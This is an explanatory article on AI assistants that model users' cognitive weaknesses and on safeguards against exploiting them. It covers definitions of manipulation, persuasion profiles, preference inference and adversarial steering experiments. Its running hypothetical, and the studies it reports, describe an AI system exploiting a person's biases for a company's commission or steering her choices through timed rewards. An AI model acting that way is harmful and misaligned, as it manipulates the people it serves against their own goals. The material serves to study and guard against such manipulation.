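# Safeguards on AI systems that model their users' cognitive weaknesses

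## What a model of a user's weaknesses is and why it can be used both ways

A user model is the information a computer system holds about a person that lets it predict their choices or reactions. Online shops and advertising networks have kept such models for years, and conversational assistants now do too. Among other things, these assistants can predict how a particular person makes mistakes, including when she hurries, what she overlooks, and which bad arguments persuade her. An assistant can use this knowledge to help her make better decisions or to steer her for someone else's benefit. Safeguards are meant to preserve the help while preventing the exploitation.

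Suppose Ana uses an assistant for shopping and budgeting, and has asked it to keep her spending on clothes under a monthly limit. The company that runs it earns a commission whenever she buys from a partner shop. After a year of purchases, the assistant can predict that Ana buys within minutes when she sees that stock is low, and that she later returns most of those purchases. One evening she is looking at a winter coat, and two remain in her size. The assistant could use the same prediction to choose either of two true replies. It could remind her that she returns most of her hurried purchases and suggest that she sleep on it, or it could open its reply by telling her that only two are left.

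### The user model and the weakness in it

An explicit user model is one that a person can read. For Ana it might be a line in the assistant's written memory ("buys fast when stock is low") or a score in a table. An implicit user model exists only in a neural network's internal activity, and reading it takes special tools. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such a tool for three open language models in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They found that the networks form guesses about the user from ordinary conversation and that editing a guess changes the answers. In their illustration, lowering the user's inferred income shifts the travel advice toward cheaper options. The guess may be wrong, because it reflects who the user appears to be. A network may or may not also represent something as specific as Ana's haste, but if it does, deleting the line from the written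 memory will not remove it.

Personalisation means changing what a system says or shows according to its user model. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, see little harm in personalisation by itself. Fitting reasons to the listener is part of honest persuasion. Someone with a history of burnout, for example, should hear the reasons for taking a break that are relevant to that history. But they say tailoring also makes manipulative techniques more effective. A person prone to anxiety, for instance, may be easier to manipulate through fear.

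A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good judgement. Many biases come from heuristics, the shortcuts people use to decide without working everything out. The bias that matters for Ana is scarcity bias, which *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes as the tendency to value things more when one believes they are scarce. Nearly everyone has some of this bias, but people differ in how much. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) cites evidence that personality, cultural background and mood all affect how strongly a given bias acts on a person. Unlike a textbook on human error, a model of Ana could capture how strongly a given bias acts on her.

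Calling Ana's haste a weakness assumes a standard that it fails to meet. One possible standard is logic. In a well-known experiment, most people judged it more likely that a woman was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which breaks a rule of probability whatever their goals. Ana has broken no such rule. Another possible standard is factual accuracy. If she believes that a coat with two left in stock usually sells out by morning, and it usually doesn't, she is mistaken. When it does sell out that fast, hurrying is sensible. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that many so-called biases are rules of thumb that serve people well in the settings where they live.

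That leaves Ana's own considered goals, which make "weakness" a fair word here. She set a limit, she keeps breaking it in the same way, and she sends the clothes back. Even this evidence isn't conclusive, because she might enjoy the impulse purchases, or the clothes might not fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes the same difficulty for philosophers who define manipulation as interference with someone's response to reasons. There are several notions of reason, such as prudential, moral and subjective, and the definition is hard to assess until its defenders pick one.

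A seller needs only to predict that Ana buys when stock is low, which requires no standard for judging her choices. An assistant built to help her does need a standard, so it must also have some idea of what she would want on reflection, which her purchases alone do not reveal. Exploiting her can therefore rely on data that is easier to collect than the data needed to help her.

### When influence becomes manipulation

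Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. In online manipulation, someone uses information technology to covertly influence another person's choices by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert, in their sense, if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision. Manipulation therefore differs from rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons a person can weigh, and from coercion, which openly leaves her only one reasonable option. They count deception as one kind of manipulation.

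Nudges, which are deliberate changes to the setting in which people choose, may or may not be manipulative. On this account, a nutrition label does not manipulate anyone, while a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly does. Susser and colleagues accept that the cafeteria may still be justified, but they argue that manipulation always does some harm because it damages the process by which a person decides, even when the manipulator steers her toward her own goals. If Ana's assistant tried to calm her by falsely telling her that the shop had plenty of coats, it would be manipulating her for her own good.

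El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define two types of AI output that are likely to shape, reinforce or change what a user believes, prefers or does. Rationally persuasive output does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output does it by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, used the distinction in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They added a useful test, which is that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. For Ana, one could ask whether she would still want the coat after a day's thought.

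Applied to her case, the two definitions agree on the easy examples and part ways on others.

| What the assistant does | Susser and colleagues | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shows Ana her record of returns and suggests waiting a day | Not manipulation | Rational persuasion |
| Opens with "only two left" because she is likely to rush, and keeps that reason quiet | Manipulation | Manipulation |
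| Tells Ana that she tends to rush, then urges her to rush now | Not manipulation, since the influence is in the open | Manipulation, if the pressure is likely to worsen her decision |
| Opens with "only two left" out of a habit picked up in training, which nobody at the company planned | Unclear, since nobody intended it | Manipulation, on the same condition |

Definitions of manipulation disagree most instructively about open appeals to a known weakness. Susser and colleagues argue that once a person learns of an influence, that knowledge becomes another thing she considers, so the decision is hers again. They suspect that cases of open temptation or guilt-tripping are mostly failed attempts to hide the strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people still call them manipulation. An older definition, published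 by the philosopher Joel Rudinow in 1978, includes such cases because it covers any attempt to influence someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the covertness account, but they note that another philosopher, Michael Klenk, has offered counterexamples to it, and they do not include covertness among their own conditions.

Their verdict looks better for Ana, because she may know that she rushes and still do it. Susser and colleagues nearly concede this when they discuss remedies. They write that telling someone she is a target does not neutralise the manipulation unless she also understands who is behind it, what strategies they are using and why. The disagreement matters for rules because, if the law required only that the assistant disclose what it was doing, a company could meet the covertness definition's requirements and still press Ana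 when she is weakest.

The definitions also differ on intention. Susser and colleagues require it, while the other definition depends only on an output's likely effect, so it suits systems whose behavior comes from training rather than from anyone's plan.

Neither definition fits this case neatly, because the coat really is running out. A true stock figure is a relevant fact, which rational persuasion relies on, but it also triggers Ana's bias. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that their distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The assistant's choice of facts counts against it here. Of everything it could tell Ana about the coat, it leads with the one fact that will stop her thinking, and it leaves out her returns.

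The damage to Ana's decision is also separate from how the purchase turns out. El-Sayed and colleagues call harm to the decision process a process harm and harm from the result an outcome harm. Ana could give in to the pressure, buy the coat and wear it happily for ten winters. She could also follow the honest advice, wait, and find it sold out.

Shops pressed customers this way long before they had assistants. A dark pattern is an interface design that leads people into choices they would not otherwise make. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010, according to *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019). False scarcity notices and fake countdown timers are standard examples. According to *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026), they push people to decide quickly on information that is limited, because there is no time to look further, and false, because there is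 no real shortage. *A Scenario Analysis* includes designs that work "covertly or overtly", so its definition doesn't require secrecy either. An ordinary low-stock notice looks the same to every visitor, but Ana's assistant could skip users who ignore such notices and show one to her late in the evening, with a figure that happens to be true.

### Where the idea came from

The study of computers that persuade began with the Stanford researcher B. J. Fogg. *Captology* (Fogg, 1997), presented at a computing conference, proposed a field of that name, an acronym built from "computers as persuasive technologies". One of the first examples was a handheld money manager that would motivate college students to spend wisely, as the budgeting half of Ana's assistant does almost thirty years later.

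A year later Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, defined persuasion as "an attempt to shape, reinforce, or change behaviors, feelings, or thoughts". An attempt requires an intention, and Fogg held that machines have none. A persuasive computer's intent comes from the people who design it, the people who give it to someone else, or a user who adopts it to change her own behaviour. Ana's assistant has conflicting intents from Ana, who adopted it to spend less, and from the company, which designed it to sell. Fogg anticipated such conflicts and listed in a small table who gains and who loses from some doubtful technologies. For example, when a slot machine has more compelling animation, its maker and the casino benefit, while players lose money and time. Fogg's main remedy was teaching people to recognise when a machine was being used to persuade them.

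Behavioural economics described the weaknesses that could be exploited. From the early 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented regular ways in which people's judgements depart from the economist's model of rational choice. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that, since the layout of a choice always influences people somehow, those who arrange it should do so to people's benefit, for instance by making saving for retirement the default. The legal scholar Ryan Calo was more pessimistic, predicting in 2014 that firms would learn to find and exploit each consumer's limits.

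A model of a user's weaknesses describes an individual, whereas Tversky and Kahneman described tendencies that most people share. Exploiting one person's weakness used to require knowing her. Rudinow thought this kept such manipulation uncommon, because "weaknesses are rarely displayed; they are betrayed," and few people have enough insight into enough others to make a practice of it. Susser and colleagues reply that technology has removed this limit. Ana, for example, never mentioned her haste to the assistant, which inferred it from her purchases. Researchers have also built persuasion profiles, which estimate how strongly one person responds to each of several influence techniques.

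### The central claim, and where a safeguard can act

The central claim in this subject is that an assistant needs the same knowledge to correct a user's weaknesses as to exploit them. If it can predict when Ana will hurry, it can slow her down or press her at that moment. Which it does depends on its objective, meaning the quantity that the company trains or instructs it to increase, and on any rules that constrain it. If the claim is right, a more accurate user model makes the assistant both more useful and more dangerous to Ana, and nobody can tell from the user model alone whether she is being helped or exploited. Experiments can test the claim because it is about how systems behave.

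A safeguard can apply to what the system infers and stores. The company could bar the assistant from recording Ana's reaction to low stock, or let her read the entry and delete it. This protects her even if the company's motives change later, but she also loses the warning.

A safeguard can instead restrict what the system does with its knowledge. The assistant would keep the entry, but a rule would let it use the entry only to warn Ana, never to sell to her. She would still benefit, but this rule is harder to enforce because the same sentence, "only two are left", may be either an honest answer to her question or a sales tactic.

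A safeguard can instead target what outsiders can check. A regulator or researcher could send the assistant the same request about the same coat twice, once with Ana's user model and once without it, and compare the replies. This paired audit does not depend on the company's description of its system. If the low-stock line moves to the top only when the assistant has Ana's user model, the auditor can ask the company to explain why.

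## How systems estimate a person's weaknesses

Ana's assistant can predict that she buys quickly when stock is low. A system can make this kind of prediction by counting which kinds of message work on her. It can also try to infer what she wants and where her choices fall short of it, which is much harder. Current assistants keep notes about their users in plain language and use a language model to draw conclusions from them.

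### Persuasion profiles

The psychologist Robert Cialdini sorted influence techniques into six principles. People tend to return favours, value what is scarce, defer to authority, stay consistent with what they have already said, follow what others do, and agree with people they like. Individuals vary a good deal in how they respond to each principle. *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) cites an earlier finding that appeals to authority raise compliance overall but can backfire with up to 35% of people. The paper describes a simple way to build a persuasion profile, with one estimated success rate for each principle.

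The input is a log of which messages the person received and whether she then did what they asked. For each kind of message, the system estimates the success rate as

(k + Mμ) / (n + M)

Here n is the number of times she has received that kind of message, and k is the number of times it worked. μ is the system's starting estimate of the success rate, before it has any data on her, for example the average among other people. M sets the weight of that starting estimate, which counts as much as M earlier messages with a success rate of μ. For a new user the estimate is μ, and as n grows it moves toward her own success rate, k/n. Statisticians call this a Beta-binomial update.

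Suppose Ana's assistant has sent her ten messages that quote a stylist's advice (an appeal to authority) and ten that mention low stock (an appeal to scarcity). She bought something after one of the stylist messages and after eight of the low-stock messages. With μ = 0.5 and M = 10, the estimate for authority is (1 + 5) / 20 = 0.30 and the estimate for scarcity is (8 + 5) / 20 = 0.65. The formula pulls her raw rates of 0.10 and 0.80 towards 0.5 because the results of only ten messages could easily be due to chance.

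A system that always sent the message with the highest estimate would settle on one kind of message too early. After one failed stylist message and one successful low-stock message, Ana's estimates would be 0.45 and 0.55, which is too weak a reason to stop sending stylist messages. Kaptein and van Halteren use randomised probability matching, also known as Thompson sampling. The system treats each estimate as a range of plausible success rates, which is wide when there are few data and narrows as more come in. It draws one number at random from each range and sends the kind of message with the highest number. After one message of each kind, the stylist message would still be chosen about a third of the time. After the ten of each in Ana's record, it would be chosen about one time in a hundred.

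Kaptein and van Halteren tested this for six months in 2011 on 1,129 users of a commercial exercise service. Users carried an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Anyone who failed to upload for three days got an email reminder, and another after six days. The researchers wrote versions of the reminder that appealed to authority, scarcity or consensus (what other users do), and randomly assigned users to four groups. They counted a reminder as a success if the user uploaded within 24 hours of opening it.

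| Group | Reminders the group received | Success rate | Dropped out of the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The plain reminder | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Best pretested | Appeals to authority, which 80 people had rated most motivating | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random | Plain, authority, scarcity or consensus, at random | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Adaptive | Whichever of the four kinds the profile selected | 26.3% | 18.9% |

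The plain reminder had the highest success rate, although the differences between groups were small enough to be chance. Reminders worked less well the more of them people had received, and adapting showed a benefit only in slowing this decline. Compared with the adaptive group, each extra reminder cut the odds of an upload by about another 4% in the control and best-pretested groups. In the random group the extra loss was about 2%, which could also be chance (p = .13). The differences in dropout were not statistically significant either.

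The random group is the right comparison for judging what the profile adds, because its users got the same variety of messages without one. It is therefore unclear from the trial whether the profile helped or people tire more slowly of varied reminders. The statistical model also assumed that all four groups started with the same success rate, and the slower decline depends partly on that assumption. No principle beat the others on average, but people did seem to differ, since the model fitted better when each person's response to each principle could vary. There was little data for estimating these differences, because users received only about nine reminders each. The profile's settings in the trial also correspond to an M of about 1.5, so a few responses could change an estimate a lot. With that M, and μ still at 0.5, Ana's record would give 0.15 for authority and 0.76 for scarcity.

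Even with plenty of data, a profile like this can mislead. Ana bought after eight low-stock messages, but she might also have bought after eight plain ones, in which case her high score is not evidence that scarcity sways her. Messages can also be mislabeled. One of the trial's two "scarcity" messages said that today was a great day to stay fit and urged users not to miss out, though nothing was in short supply. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) describes giving people a questionnaire about their tendencies, which provides a starting estimate, but their answers may not match how they shop.

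A profile also has no entry for what Ana wants, so it cannot show whether she regrets her hurried purchases.

### Inferring goals and biases together

Inferring someone's goals from her behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Most methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. But Ana's haste isn't random, so if she repeatedly bought nearly sold-out items, a system that made this assumption would infer that she likes nearly sold-out items.

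*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that also considers false beliefs and a bias called hyperbolic discounting. People with this bias discount a reward steeply for the first short delay and more gently after that. In a simple version, a person divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until she gets it. She then takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 to her now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

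The test case was a person walking across a small map with a few places to eat. A naive discounter sets out for the vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in to temptation there. A sophisticated discounter foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program takes the map and the walker's path as input. It considers many possible walkers, each with a different mix of tastes, beliefs, discounting and randomness, and calculates how likely each would be to take that path. It then outputs a probability for each explanation. For example, if the path leads past a closed noodle shop, one explanation is that the walker wanted noodles and believed the shop was open.

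In one test the walker went to the doughnut shop twice and to the cafe once. The program still put the probability that the walker preferred the cafe at 0.59, because temptation could explain the doughnuts and only a liking for the cafe explained the detour. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% agreed. A version that did not model this bias concluded that the walker preferred doughnuts. Both figures are only slightly above half, and agreement with human judges is a weak check because the walker was fictional and had no real preference to identify.

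The program can find only the biases that its designers wrote into it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested the effect of leaving one out, using simulated people whose goals they knew. Treating a systematic bias as random error sometimes produced worse guesses about those goals than ignoring the behaviour altogether. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often produced better guesses than assuming random error.

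They also found that a biased person can reveal more about her goals than a rational one, if the system models the bias correctly. In their driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whatever speed they liked. Short-sighted drivers tried to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged normally if they didn't, so their driving showed how much they cared about it. If this holds for real people, an accurate estimate of Ana's haste would also help an assistant work out what she wants. A safeguard that kept the assistant from learning about her haste could then make it worse at understanding her goals.

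*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tried to learn the biases from data instead of listing them in advance. The researchers simulated people crossing small grid maps to reach rewards on certain squares. Some discounted hyperbolically, some planned only a few steps ahead, and some were over- or underconfident about where a step would take them. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how these simulated people planned, then used it to infer the rewards. To score the result, they planned a route using the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it would collect.

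Assuming that everyone planned perfectly gave an average of 67.0% of the maximum, and assuming perfect planning plus random slips gave 79.7%. Learning the biases gave 89.5% when the network first trained on some tasks with known goals, and 86.4% when it instead started as a near-perfect planner and adjusted from there. Without known goals or that starting point, the score fell to 2.6%.

Yet this version was the best at predicting what people would do, at least for simulated people who acted on their biases without added randomness. For the naive discounter, it predicted 71.1% of moves on new maps, compared with 61.8% for the version that started as a near-perfect planner. But it had learned almost nothing about the goals behind those moves, so a model like it would be enough for selling Ana a coat but not for helping her.

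The experiment is far from a working method. Shah and colleagues judged that the neural network's poor planning reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. For simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact planning program recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the network trained on examples with known goals recovered 86.9%.

### Why behaviour alone cannot identify a weakness

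*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a mathematical explanation for the collapse to 2.6%. Let R be what a person wants, p the process that turns her wants into choices, including all her biases, and π what she does in every situation. Then p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function R can fit a person's behavior π. For any R, there is a process p that produces π regardless of what the person wants. Observing her in more situations doesn't help identify R, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

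Suppose Ana buys when stock is low and waits when it is plentiful, without exception. At least four explanations fit.

| Explanation | What Ana wants | How she chooses | What would help her when two coats are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | To wait, whatever the stock | Well when there is plenty, badly when there is little | Suggesting that she wait |
| Preference | To buy things that are nearly gone and wait otherwise | Well | Telling her that two are left |
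| Habit | Nothing in particular | By a fixed routine | Nothing |
| Reversal | To wait when stock is low and buy when it is plentiful | By always picking the worse option | Suggesting that she wait |

All four explanations make the same predictions about what Ana will do. Her returns don't show which one is correct, since she might simply enjoy the chase. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post on the result, observes that physicists can ignore the choice between two theories that will always predict the same things. The choice matters for an assistant here because the explanations call for different advice.

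Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate the explanation. Preference, habit and reversal are among the simplest by this measure, because each needs little more than a description of what Ana does. The weakness explanation also has to include how strong her bias is and when it acts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes it more complex. They do prove that flipping the sign of both the goal and the process, which turns the preference row into the reversal row, barely changes the length of the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

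It is implausible that Ana always picks what she likes least, but sometimes two opposite goals are both plausible. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. Alice stays in. She may want his money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Her decision fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

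People routinely settle such questions with what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. These cannot come from observation alone. One is that when Ana calmly sets a spending limit, she means it. Setting the limit is just more behaviour, and someone could read it as a ritual she enjoys. Treating the limit as her goal is sensible, but it is a choice the assistant's designers have to make. They should make it carefully, since people's reports of their own values can change with something as small as the order of the questions.

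More data of the same kind cannot replace such an assumption. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two situations that would produce exactly the same personal history but call for different actions. Any method that relies only on that history will choose the wrong action at least half the time in one of the two, however long the history is. Reliable statements from the person, experiments, or a justified narrowing of the possibilities can separate the situations. For example, Ana's assistant could ask her whether she likes buying things at the last moment.

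Shah and colleagues' two successful versions relied on assumptions of this sort. One started the network as a near-perfect planner, which assumes that people are roughly competent and so rules out the reversal in the table. The other trained it on tasks with known goals, so that it could learn the bias directly. If Ana needs printer ink, an assistant can infer with fair confidence that she wants a cheap cartridge that fits, and can observe whether a low-stock notice makes her overpay. Using that observation to explain how she buys coats also requires assuming that she chooses in the same way in both cases. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have different biases for different tasks.

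Some stronger results depend on assumptions about how a person decides. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that someone's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments reveals how much they value each outcome, apart from a constant. The proof takes the person's way of deciding as known, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning what suits them. Under one assumption about how they learn, an observer can work out only their favourite action in each situation. Under a stricter assumption, which real people don't meet, the observer can also estimate how they value the alternatives.

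A further problem for a commercial assistant is that its own messages influence the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system may show people manipulative advertisements and then naively conclude from their purchases that they really like the products. If Ana's assistant used stock figures to press her to buy all winter, her record would show many hurried purchases that look like a preference.

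### Written memory in current assistants

Conversational assistants keep records that look quite different from a table of scores. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the assistant can draw on material including past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. When ChatGPT began saving notes in 2024, it did so only on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer method, in which a background process goes through many past conversations and compiles what seems useful. The version OpenAI released in 2026 picks up details mentioned in conversation without being asked to remember them.

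Claude, Anthropic's assistant, saves short entries on separate topics while the user chats. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, these entries cover the user's work and projects, the people and places in her life, and how she likes to communicate. By default Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, and it never stores certain items, such as criminal history and financial account numbers. Neither list includes how a person makes decisions, though the list of sensitive subjects is open-ended. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now uses the same memory for ordinary chats and for the longer tasks that users hand over to it.

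Each time Ana writes, the system gives the language model a text containing her message, the company's instructions and any stored material that seems relevant. None of this changes the model itself. When a user asks about an earlier conversation, for example, Claude searches the user's old chats and adds the passages it finds to the text. ChatGPT looks for stored details when they are likely to improve a reply, and may also use them to word a web search. Ana's history could therefore affect both which coats the assistant finds and what it tells her about them.

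Such a memory can reveal a weakness that no entry names. Suppose Ana's contains these four notes:

- Wants to spend at most 150 euros a month on clothes
- Returned a jacket and two pairs of boots this autumn
- Usually shops after ten in the evening
- Prefers short answers without long comparisons

Each note is harmless on its own and could help the assistant serve Ana. But a capable language model that read them alongside a question about a coat with only two left in stock could infer that she is likely to rush, without needing to write that down. A rule against storing weaknesses would therefore leave all four notes in place. Ana may not even have mentioned the returns, because the assistant could find the receipts in a connected email account. The network's internal activity may also encode guesses about her that appear in no file.

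Users can read much of this material. Anthropic lists every saved topic in the settings, where users can edit or delete each one. OpenAI provides a summary but warns that it can leave out details. It also warns that the sources shown below a reply may not include everything that shaped the reply. Ana could read the summary, find no mention of haste, and still get replies that depend on that information.

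Written notes also go wrong in ways that a persuasion profile does not. A profile records how many messages each score is based on, whereas a note such as "buys fast when stock is low" could rest on a single evening. It could also describe the wrong person, if Ana was buying a present her sister had asked for. Notes can also become outdated, as in OpenAI's example of an assistant that recommends restaurants in Singapore to someone who has already flown home. The 2026 system corrects this by rewriting a planned trip as a past one once the date has passed. Ana's haste has no end date, so the assistant would have to notice from her behaviour if she learned to wait.

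In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's memory, the score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The score for following preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, and the score for staying accurate as time passes rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. These tests check, for example, whether a user who has said she is vegetarian gets vegetarian recipes. They don't check whether the assistant is right about a tendency the user has never described. Checking this for Ana would require a record of what she does when the assistant mentions low stock and when it doesn't. The exercise trial collected this kind of data by assigning messages at random, but the messages in an ordinary chat history aren't randomly assigned.

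## How one model serves both correction and exploitation

Suppose Ana's assistant did have such a record, and could predict fairly well what she would do if it mentioned low stock and if it didn't. The message it sent would still depend on its objective and its policy, the rule for choosing what to show her.

### The argument in symbols

Let x be something the system could show a person, h what it knows about her, and y what she might do in response. The user model gives P(y | x, h), the probability of each response. The objective gives U(y), the value of that response to whoever set the objective. The policy picks the x with the highest expected value, which is

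Σ P(y | x, h) U(y)

added up over everything she might do. P and U are separate, so a company can replace U and leave P exactly as it was.

Suppose the company earns 10 euros if Ana buys the coat tonight, and that she could end up either 20 euros worse off, counting the trouble of returning it, or 20 euros better off because she wears it for years.

| What the assistant says first | Chance that Ana buys tonight | Expected commission | Expected effect on Ana if she would regret buying | Expected effect on Ana if she would be glad |
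|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only two left" | 80% | 8 euros | −16 euros | +16 euros |
| A reminder of her returns | 30% | 3 euros | −6 euros | +6 euros |

An assistant that maximises the commission opens with the stock figure. An assistant that maximises Ana's benefit gives the reminder if she would regret buying, because that reduces her expected loss from 16 euros to 6. If she would be glad of the coat, it opens with the stock figure too. Both assistants rely on the same two percentages, which don't show which of the last two columns describes her.

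A longer exchange is harder to plan, because each message affects how the user takes the next one. The usual tool is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually shifts towards those that score well on the objective. If the company changes the objective, it has to retrain the program, but it can keep the user model.

### Steering people with a learned model

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built this arrangement. They first trained a small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, to predict people's next choice in a simple task. They then froze the network and trained a second system, the adversary, to steer the network's choices. The adversary needed hundreds of thousands of training steps, which would have taken far too long with real people. Finally, they tested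 the adversary on new volunteers.

In the choice task, a person picks the left or right square 100 times, and a smiley or sad face shows whether each pick earned a cent. Before each pick, the adversary decides which squares carry a reward. It tries to make the person favour one square, the target, but must place exactly 25 rewards on each side. The network had learned from 484 people who did the task without an adversary. With the adversary, 157 new people chose the target 70% of the time. The 50% baseline is a naive expectation based on the equal rewards, not a result from a control group.

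Simulations against the network showed the adversary's tactics. It first rewarded the target until the player settled on it. It then placed the other square's rewards on trials when the network predicted that the player would not pick that square, so the player didn't see them. If the player strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated player tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try elsewhere, so the adversary put a reward on the other square right after each such try, when the player was unlikely to pick it. Every reward was real, and the adversary steered the player through timing, as with Ana's coat.

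The network's fixed settings describe people in general, while its running summary tracks the choices of the person playing. The summary therefore works as an implicit user model, which the system builds within a hundred choices. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test a version of the choice task without this tracking on people, so their result does not show how much the tracking added.

In the response task, the adversary exploited a weakness that most people share and used no information about the individual. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common shape, which made up 90% of them, but not for the rare one. The adversary could decide only when the rare shapes appeared. After it trained on a network fitted to 770 people, 139 new people made an average of 11.7 errors each, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes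 near the end, when people make more errors, but kept them spread out, presumably because a cluster would have made people more careful.

The trust game is the closest test of the central claim, because Dezfouli and colleagues used one network for two objectives. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns any share of the result. The researchers collected training data from 232 investors whose trustee repaid at random. They trained one policy to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. They tested the profit-seeking policy on 209 people and the fairness-seeking policy on 155. The profit-seeking policy earned more than the fairness-seeking policy or the random trustee, and the fairness-seeking policy left the smallest earnings gap of the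 three.

Both policies repaid small early investments generously, which encouraged people to invest more. The profit-seeking policy then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fairness-seeking policy began repaying in proportion to the investment. If someone invested 10 units, for example, it returned about 30% of the tripled amount, which left each player with roughly 20. Someone who saw only the early repayments might not have been able to tell the policies apart.

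Sharing the earnings equally is a cooperative use of the model, but it doesn't correct a weakness. The researchers could calculate the gap in earnings from the score without having to find out what any investor wanted or whether she was making a mistake.

The random trustee also made it easier for one network to serve both objectives, because it tried generous and stingy repayments throughout the game and so produced data on how people react to each. A shop that has sent Ana only sales messages might predict her reaction to the next one very well but have little idea how she would react to a reminder of her returns. Dezfouli and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which the network predicts poorly when an adversary pushes it into situations missing from its training data. A company can swap the objective freely only if the user model also predicts reactions to the messages that the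 new objective favours.

George, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Attractor Inversion*, have since built an audit method on the choice and response tasks.

### How accurate the model has to be

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. They then tested each adversary against the learner the other had trained on. The four results below come from simulations of the choice task and show the share of choices that went to the target.

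| | Against simulated people | Against simulated Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary built for people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Adversary built for Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Against simulated people, the adversary built for Q-learning lost more than two thirds of its advantage over the 50% baseline, so exploitation depends on a reasonably accurate model of how the target chooses. But people differ from Q-learning far more than Ana differs from other shoppers, so the comparison can't show what a model of Ana herself would add. Even the adversary built for people did better against the simulation (76.4%) than against real people (70%), possibly because the people in the test came from a different pool.

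People can form an accurate idea of how others choose without training a network. The choice task comes from a competition announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which invited researchers to bias people's picks as strongly as they could. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe an entry they wrote by hand, based on the single idea that people like regularity. Their program rewarded every second pick of the target at first, then every third, and so on. It broke off the pattern whenever the player tried the other square. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, about the same as with the trained adversary, although nobody tested the two side by side. Despite favoring the target, players earned no more than they would have by picking at random.

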